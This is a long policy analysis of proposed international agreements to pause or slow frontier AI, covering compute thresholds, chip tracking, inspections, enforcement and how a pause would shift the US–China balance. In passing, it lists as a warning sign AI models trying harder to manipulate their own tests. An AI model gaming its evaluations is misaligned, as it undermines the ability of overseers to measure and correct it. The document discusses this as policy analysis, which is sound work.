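In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (*AI 2040*). The group wants the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would still roughly double every year, so the slowdown would not feel slow to most people.

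The Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Governments would pause AI development once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, found its risks unacceptable (Existential Risk Observatory, *New AI safety treaty paper out*). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review other proposals made since 2023 and recommend this one in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

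The last two appeared within days of each other in September 2026. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposes a pact between governments that remain suspicious of each other. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. Amodei's first pacing essay lists four levels of agreement with authoritarian governments, which AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests of models before release; a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement; and a full pause.

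| Proposal | Who must hold back | Measure | When restraint begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Every country, led by the US and China | Computation used in training, and numbers of chips | As soon as the treaty takes effect |
| Plan A | The major powers and their companies | Declared chips and data centres | As soon as the deal takes effect |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | At least the US and China | Risk, as safety institutes judge it | When the institutes find the risk unacceptable |
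| Wagman's pact | The US and China | Agreed warning signs | When danger is growing faster than safeguards |
| Amodei's levels | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Uses, test results, speed of self-improvement, overall pace | As governments agree to each level |

MIRI and the AI Futures Project would restrict AI from the start. The Existential Risk Observatory and Wagman would have governments sign now and stop only when evidence of danger appears. That may be easier to sign, because a government that thinks the danger is distant doesn't expect to give up anything soon. But the hardest argument, about whether it is time to stop, would then take place when a lab is about to build something valuable.

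### Who counts as a rival

Scher and colleagues want every country to join. They estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. Companies would not sign anything, because each government would be responsible for the labs on its territory.

A country that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them from members. It could still rent computing power in a member's data centres, where inspectors would watch how it used the chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material.

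Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to deal with because their past releases can't be recalled. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the MIRI draft would allow, and many are freely available. The draft lets people run these models but limits how much more anyone can train them.

### Counting computation

The MIRI draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before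 the treaty could not exceed 10²³ operations.

Governments would also track the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update its register at least every 90 days. Because 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, somebody with an unregistered cluster just below the limit could train a small model, but training a banned one would take years.

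The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector who finds a run above the limit doesn't have to prove what it was for.

A fixed limit on training computation becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After a little over four years, the computation needed would be a hundredth of today's, and 16 H100 chips could train in a week a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

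Regulators could lower the limit to keep up. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency with the power to do this. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The MIRI draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. The ban makes the limit last longer but gives inspectors a much harder job. They would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but they concede that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. The limit stays easy to check only while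 this research ban works, and the ban is itself hard to check.

Plan A also sets numerical limits, but on production. Member countries would let their total output of computing power and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American caps would be 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*. Its writer expects this to be the hardest part to negotiate because there is no obvious way to split the total. Consumer chips may eventually need limits as well. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if their production seemed likely to double, Plan A's response would be to cap it, redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI, or do both.

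### Testing what a model can do

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time testers find a dangerous ability, the model exists, and someone could steal it or use it in secret. Governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

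Test results can also be disputed. Even with full access to its own model, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. A Chinese lab would have good reason to contest an American finding about its model. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told AP that regulation will be weaker without "scientifically valid" tests.

To try to avoid the timing problem, Wagman proposes that labs act on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in computing use. When the agreed signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, labs would slow or pause specified work before a model reached the dangerous ability. Some of these signs are much easier to observe from outside than others. Satellites might detect a new power line,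 but only someone inside a lab can tell how much of its research AI is doing.

Amodei's third level has a similar problem, since governments would have to measure how fast AI improves itself. He argues that slowing this improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" while making AI much safer. The waiting period in his second essay partly avoids the measurement, because days are easy to count. But it applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", as Lifland quotes him, so somebody must still decide which models qualify.

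The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that labs may use for AI research. Lifland thinks contested judgements about whether to block a model are unavoidable because so little is known about assessing AI risk, but he still wants governments to have that power because he trusts companies even less. OpenAI's proposed limit based on perplexity falls between the two approaches, since it sets a numerical limit but applies it to the model's performance rather than to computing power.

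An agreement can use both operation counts and model tests, for different purposes. In the MIRI draft, the number of operations in a training run determines whether it needs permission, and tests of the permitted models help to show whether the threshold should be lower. If a test is wrong, the ban on large runs still stands.

### Who decides

The MIRI draft gives most of the power to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. A technical body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

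If Washington thought that China was hiding a data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours. But the Council approves these inspections by consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. Refusing would look suspicious, but it would not break the treaty. Under the draft treaty, each government would therefore keep its own intelligence effort and receive everything that the technical body learns. In the last resort, each would judge for itself whether the other was complying, as governments did during the nuclear test moratoria.

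Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, safety institutes would judge whether a pause was needed. They know more about testing models than diplomats do, but they belong to governments that want their own labs to succeed. The voting rule would matter a lot. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each notice a real danger 80 per cent of the time, raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and judge independently. If either could start a pause, they would catch 96 per cent of real dangers but stop development needlessly in 19 per cent of safe cases. If both had to agree, they would stop development needlessly in only 1 per cent of safe cases but miss 36 per cent of real dangers. A government whose labs were behind might also encourage its institute to find the leader's model dangerous.

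*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A contains only half of a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but has no real procedure for making decisions. Two governments could then look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it was breaking the deal, just as readers of the EU's climate offer could disagree about what counted as "comparable" efforts.

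Countries and companies left out of the decisions may object to whoever makes them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI lab Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" cannot write the rules, AP reported. He was criticising Amodei's idea that leading labs should agree on limits among themselves, but everyone else would make the same complaint about a council of two governments. Under the MIRI draft, other members can recommend changes, but the Council could ignore them.

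### What inspectors could check today

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate most of them within days or weeks, and could combine satellite images with sales records from chipmakers. Smaller sites are much harder to find.

| Task | Their estimate |
|---|---|
| Find a site with 100,000 H100s | Easy |
| Find a site with 10,000 | Probably also fairly easy |
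| Find a site with 1,000 | Unclear |
| Find a site with fewer than 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| Check that chips at a known site are not training a large model | Possible with inspectors on site |
| Check chips remotely, even against a capable state that fears being caught | Two to five years of development |
| Check that an existing model is not doing dangerous work | Unclear, and harder as models improve |

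Inspectors could check training partly by requiring slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections than running one for customers, so slow cables would leave the chips able to answer requests but unable to train large models. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun part of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

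Until remote checks are ready, inspectors would have to be present or the chips would have to be off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by other researchers that estimated the checks would be ready in two to five years, and they saw no significant progress in the year after it. They think less secure versions could be ready in months, and that engineers could fit mature devices to existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

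These estimates come from people who want a pause, so they may be optimistic. Friedman is more sceptical in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He reports that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the systems it needs don't exist, and core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. The plan calls for declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the missing 1 per cent grew as fast as the rest, it would equal 50 million H100s in 2032, measured against the American cap alone. That is 500 times the size of a site Scher and colleagues consider easy to find today.

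Friedman also points out that no inspection system removes the need for trust. Each government would have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and believe that the other was not using inspections to spy.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start with easier steps, by exchanging confidential information about their data centres each year and telling each other before starting large training runs. Neither step would slow AI development, but each government could check what it was told against what its own intelligence services saw.

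### A large run declared as deployment

Suppose a Chinese company starts a month-long job on 50,000 H100-equivalents and declares that it is running an existing model for customers, but American officials suspect that it is training a new one.

The MIRI draft defines training as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that it learns, so even small updates made while serving customers would count, whatever the company called them. Inspectors would already be watching the site and could compare its power use and network traffic with the declaration. If the technical body still could not tell whether the chips were being used for training, the operator would have to switch them off, which would be expensive for an honest company.

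A hidden training run could break the limit before inspectors arrived. If 16 H100s take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, 50,000 take less than six hours. The draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, and a challenge inspection adds up to another day. In that time, the run could pass the limit about 25 times over. Preventing this would require continuous monitoring or cables too slow for training. China could also veto an order to switch the chips off, and Washington would then have to decide alone how to respond.

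Even if the company was telling the truth, the run might help build a stronger model by generating text for a later model to learn from, or by doing AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were too weak to contribute much to AI research. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so this gap has become much more important.

Wagman's pact would treat the same run differently. An unusual rise in computing use is one of her warning signs, whatever the company calls the work, so the two governments could investigate without first proving that it was training. But a popular new product would cause the same rise. Suppose 10 of every 100 such rises come from a hidden training run, and the pact flags nine of those and 27 of the other 90. Three quarters of the flags would then be false alarms.

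A rival could accept that the alarm was valid and still continue. Wagman's brake applies to specified steps in developing AI, and the company would say that it was only serving customers, so it had no such step to pause. The dispute would again be about how to label the company's work. Governments could reduce the problem by acting only when two warning signs appeared together, though they would then miss some real cases. They could also agree beforehand how long a company had to prove its claim, and that it must switch off the chips if it failed. That would make the pact more like the MIRI draft, including the burden on honest companies.

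### What follows a breach

In the simple game, B responds to A's cheating by resuming its own programme. Under the MIRI draft, if one country cheats, the others keep their pause and try to stop the cheater. Its drafters think that superintelligence built by anyone would probably kill everyone, so a second country racing would only make things worse.

Under the draft, members would first demand an explanation for a suspected violation. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. Any member could also take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, that member would first have to try measures such as sanctions and visa bans. It would also have to name its targets publicly and say what would make it stop. The other members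 would promise not to retaliate.

The drafters cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat is much less believable against the two countries that matter most. Losing access to chips is a more credible penalty for them. This penalty also lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, from a third to a quarter in the earlier example if a cheat who is caught ends up with 0 instead of 1.

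Plan A relies on "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. The name echoes nuclear deterrence, and the plan threatens the computing power a cheat would need so that breaking the deal is not worth it. Wagman also accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the deal is the better choice.

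Scher and colleagues admit that a covert project might get far enough that leaders would have to weigh the danger of letting it finish against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### Ending the pause

A pause can end on a date, after a finding that it is safe to continue, or by a vote. Amodei's waiting period ends on a date unless an agency extends it. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a finding by institutes starts the pause, and presumably another finding by the same institutes would end it. In Plan A, development pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI can do nearly all office work, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

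The pause in the MIRI draft has no end date. Its drafters suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring. They leave the details open, so "years of success" could mean three or 30, and researchers who can study only weaker models may never agree that their methods will work on a superintelligence. Review conferences, the first after three years, would let governments debate the question regularly but wouldn't oblige them to decide it.

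In practice the pause would end only when the Council's members agreed to end it, so either Washington or Beijing could prolong it indefinitely. By contrast, the halt Eisenhower offered in 1958 would have lapsed after a year unless he renewed it. Under that rule, either government could restart the race by not renewing the pause. The drafters would rather risk a pause that lasts too long because they think ending one too early could be fatal.

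Their draft also deals with Hassabis's objection that a race would restart with far more computing power. It bans research into better AI chips and lets the Council cap how many chips factories may produce each year. Plan A's production limit is much looser. At fourfold growth a year, the world could have 64 times as much new computing power after three years, so a pause that ended suddenly would lead to a much faster race.

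A country could leave the MIRI treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. Few governments would leave on those terms in order to race, since they would do better to keep their chips and either defy the treaty or cheat while remaining members. The drafters acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions.

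## How a mutual pause would change the balance between the United States and China

Before agreeing to a pause, each government would want to know how it would compare with the other at the end. That depends on how far ahead the United States is now, what the pause stops, and how much computing power each country has when it ends.

Recent estimates of the American lead run from about three to 12 months, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capabilities. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A later Epoch comparison put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are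 under threat as models may fall behind*.

The British government's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models were catching up with closed frontier models. NDTV reported earlier in 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may have widened again since. Tom's Hardware suggested in late November that it could reach nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese labs to rent American chips and American labs had made their models harder to copy.

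Amodei gave an even higher figure, writing in November that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Ortutay reports. Part of the difference may come from unreleased models. Epoch dates a model from its public release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

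Most of these estimates measure how long ago American labs had a model as good as China's best is today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap determines whether China could catch up during a pause, but it is harder to estimate because doing so requires assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

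### Computing power

The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past.

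The institute thinks Chinese labs recover about half of that through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A developer can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask (CNAS, 2026). Distillation is common and often legitimate, but American labs object when rivals do it secretly and on a huge scale.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much lead time computing power provides. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months of lead. At that rate, American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, or about three and a half to seven months per doubling. Nobody knows the rate precisely, though it matters a great deal for any pause that limits computing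 power.

The gap in chip output is wider than the gap in chips already installed. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, a figure that presumably includes the chips Taiwanese factories make for American companies. According to The Decoder, an analysis cited by Anthropic puts the computing power supplied by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and China could supply enough for only about 16 per cent of the AI chips Huawei made this year.

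China relies on American chips, and 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. The American rule of 16 November targets data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

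### Three designs for a 12-month pause

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and a mutual pause lasts 12 months. One month of progress is what either country's best models would gain in an ordinary month. With no pause, both countries would gain 12 months of progress and the lead would stay at eight months. If only the United States paused, China would end up four months ahead.

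| Design | US gains | China gains | US lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on all training | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ceiling at the best American model's level | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Speed limit that halves both countries' progress | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Speed limit that halves only American progress | 6 | 12 | 2 |

A pause on all training would leave the gap between the United States and China roughly unchanged, but the usual estimates would show it growing. They measure how long ago American labs reached China's current level, so an eight-month gap at the start of a 12-month pause would be measured as 20 months at the end, even though China would need no longer than before to close it. Chinese officials who saw only that number might conclude that the pause had hurt their country.

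Under a ceiling at the level of the best American model, China would catch up after eight months and the two countries would be level for the last four. China could even work at two thirds of its ordinary speed and still reach the ceiling within the 12 months. A higher ceiling would preserve some of the American lead. If the two governments set it eight months of progress above the best American model, the United States would gain eight months and China 12, and the lead would shrink to four. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence are ceilings of this kind, so where it sets the first one matters to Washington as well as to safety researchers.

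A limit on the pace of AI development can apply to every lab on paper but slow only the leader in practice. Anthropic's 14-day wait would do this, since it covers only models that advance the frontier, and limits on automated research could too. Ortutay reports an estimate by METR, the non-profit with staff inside Anthropic, that the company's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. Suppose American labs would now make 24 months of progress in a year while Chinese labs made 12. Without a limit, the American lead would grow from eight months to 20. A limit of one month of progress per month would keep the lead at eight months without slowing Chinese labs.

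The effect of a limit on computing power would depend on how it was set. If both countries halved the chips they used for AI research, the ratio would still be 16 to one in favor of the United States. If both got the same allowance, the United States would lose its whole advantage, which the Institute for Progress estimates at 13 months.

### What carries on while training stops

Most pause proposals leave a lot of activity alone, and some of it would shift the balance.

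| Activity | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| Making chips | The United States, though less so in a very long pause |
| Building data centres | The United States |
| Research on efficiency | Probably China |
| Deployment | China in industry, the United States in revenue |
| Copying released models | China, if the pause allows it |

A year of chip production would widen the American advantage, but by less than the output figures suggest. Suppose American labs start with 16 units of computing power and China with one. If the Americans add another 16 units, and China adds a fiftieth as many from its own factories and gets none from abroad, the ratio rises to about 24. If each doubling of the ratio is worth three and a quarter months, the American advantage would grow from 13 months to about 15.

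Over a longer pause, China's chip industry could catch up. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects this to take ten years, and the MIRI draft allows a halt lasting decades. There is little sign of it happening sooner. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's 2022 Ascend 910B had a third of the raw speed of Nvidia's H100 and cost a third as much, so buyers got the same speed for their money. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will offer 2 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) for running models, compared with 50 for Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

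China's electricity supply would not close the gap with the United States. China generates about twice as much power, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and AI labs need chips to use the rest. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese talent and data would not close the gap either, because they are real strengths but would not change much during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

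Research on efficiency probably helps the follower because ideas leak. According to Epoch AI, researchers gossip and change jobs, and smaller labs work out from public information what the leaders did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. A 12-month pause would give Chinese labs time to absorb much of what American labs knew at the start. American labs would probably discover more in the meantime because they have more chips for experiments, so China's gain would depend on whether those discoveries leaked as quickly as the old ones did.

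Chan told a congressional committee in April that Beijing cares more about using AI across the economy than about reaching AGI, so continued deployment during a pause would suit it. A factory can install existing models for years without needing a better one. But American companies earn far more from deployment than Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make. American labs could spend that money during a pause on data centres to use once the pause ended.

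The wording of a pause would determine whether China could keep copying American models. Distillation means training one model on another's output, so a stop on all training would ban it, while a ceiling at the American level would allow it until China caught up. A ban would be hard to enforce because small models need little computing power. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from its own best model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation from American models was in mainstream industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

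American labs could make copying harder without China's agreement. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Labs could also hold back models for longer. In ChinaTalk's example, copying gains China six months, and American labs keep each model private for an extra six months. Chinese labs then lose about six months of fresh material, and the balance hardly changes.

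### Who restarts faster

When a pause ends, the country with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. Even if the pause had brought the two countries' models level, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power would eventually give the United States a new lead of 13 months, or about six and a half with distillation, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. Computing power may therefore matter more than the lead in models. The same estimate suggests that the United States would be better off with 16 times the chips and equal models than with an eight-month lead and equal chips.

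AI that does research would strengthen this case. A lab with 16 times as many chips can run up to 16 times as many copies of a model, so a country with more chips could have more AI systems doing research even if both countries' systems were equally good. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese labs think recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

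Chinese labs that caught up with American ones would also have nobody left to copy. They would have to do the expensive work themselves, mainly reinforcement learning, which takes up more than half of American labs' computing power. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an early example. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July to stop distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader. He accepted that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind.

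American labs would not necessarily restart training faster than Chinese labs in the first weeks after a pause. Their chips would be busy serving customers during the pause, and Amazon already says it can't meet demand this year or next, so the labs would have to take chips away from paying users. A country that had prepared its data and code could start at once, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear tests in 1961.

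A ceiling would therefore bring the two countries level just as the limit comes off, when each has the most reason to rush, a drawback that the table doesn't show. In a paper published in May, Anthropic hoped that democracies would build a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a "neck-and-neck race" with China. Raising the ceiling in small steps instead of removing it at once would keep either country from rushing ahead, but the governments would have to agree on each step.

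### Does any pause help the follower?

A complete stop that both countries kept would leave China as far behind as before, except for what it gained from leaks. China would catch up if only the United States paused, or if both countries agreed to a cap at the current American level. Many Americans nonetheless assume that any delay helps China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts".

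Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, 80,000 Hours notes. If that doubled the computing power of Chinese labs, the United States would lose about three months of its lead, as much as it would lose from a three-month unilateral halt. If every month of lead matters, that is a reason to oppose both.

Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy people who say the United States should get further ahead so that it can be comfortable with slowing down. Qian heard this argument from several people on a visit to Washington, but none could say how far ahead would be enough. Qian also quotes Amodei's advice to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", which has no stopping point. A government could use such a condition to put off a pause indefinitely, since it can always wish for a bigger lead.

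Amodei argues that a moderate slowdown gives up little. AP reports that he compares his speed limit with the Cold War treaties that, in his words, capped missiles "while preserving each country's deterrent". In the example above, though, the limit keeps the United States from adding 12 months to its lead. The true loss is probably smaller, since faster progress on American models would also speed up progress on Chinese ones. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American boat, who speeds up and slows down with it. If China captured half of the extra American speed, the lead would grow to 14 months without a limit, and the limit would reduce it by six.

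Whether six months is "little" depends on what a country can do with the lead. A country with enough missiles to retaliate gains little from having more, so both sides could accept a cap. Nobody has shown that a lead in AI works the same way. If the first country to automate AI research stays ahead permanently, a few months could determine which country that is, though in that case the slowdown would also prevent the greatest danger.

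### Would China accept second place?

A complete stop that both sides kept would suit Washington because it would preserve the American lead, and Beijing might refuse it for the same reason. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade if it wants a mutual deal.

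Chips are the obvious trade to restrict. If American chips provide two thirds of China's computing power, losing all of them would put China about five months further behind, by the exchange rate above. The effect would be slower in practice, because China would immediately lose only the chips it rents and would keep those it owns. Pressure on other countries can also reduce China's supply. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

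China has already shown that it can do without some American chips and can retaliate. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Beijing planned to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip only in exceptional cases, after Washington had agreed to sell it. According to GZERO Media, Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively. Washington also used up some of its leverage in November, when it tightened the rules without asking for a pause in return.

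A threat like Salib's works only if the pressure stops when the other side gives in. To reward a Chinese pause, the United States would have to sell or rent China more chips, and each doubling of China's computing power would shorten the American lead by about three months. Amodei wants to negotiate with China and keep the export controls, so his plan offers Beijing a limit on American progress but no chips. Salib's threat would be more persuasive if it came with an offer of chips, but those chips would reduce the computing advantage that makes a pause safe for Washington.

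China might mind trailing the United States less than Salib thinks, at least for a while. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan to stay one or two years behind America's models for about a decade while building up its own chip industry and leading in applications. A one-year pause fits that plan because deployment would continue. An indefinite pause fits it less well because it would keep China's models behind even after its chips had caught up.

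The country that is behind may gain the most from a freeze. If American labs are speeding up and Chinese labs expect to fall further behind, a freeze now would spare China a gap it could not close later. Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei's September essay is weak evidence of how it would respond to a freeze, since the essay also asked for chip controls. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

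Even if both governments cared only about the size of the American lead, they could agree to a freeze if each expected to do worse in a race. Suppose Washington thinks the lead will shrink from eight months to four, and Beijing thinks it will grow to 12. Both would be glad to hold it at eight. The British figures give Washington some reason to worry, and the November reports give Beijing some. If each side instead believed the figures more favorable to it, Washington would expect the lead to grow, Beijing would expect it to shrink, and neither would want to stop.
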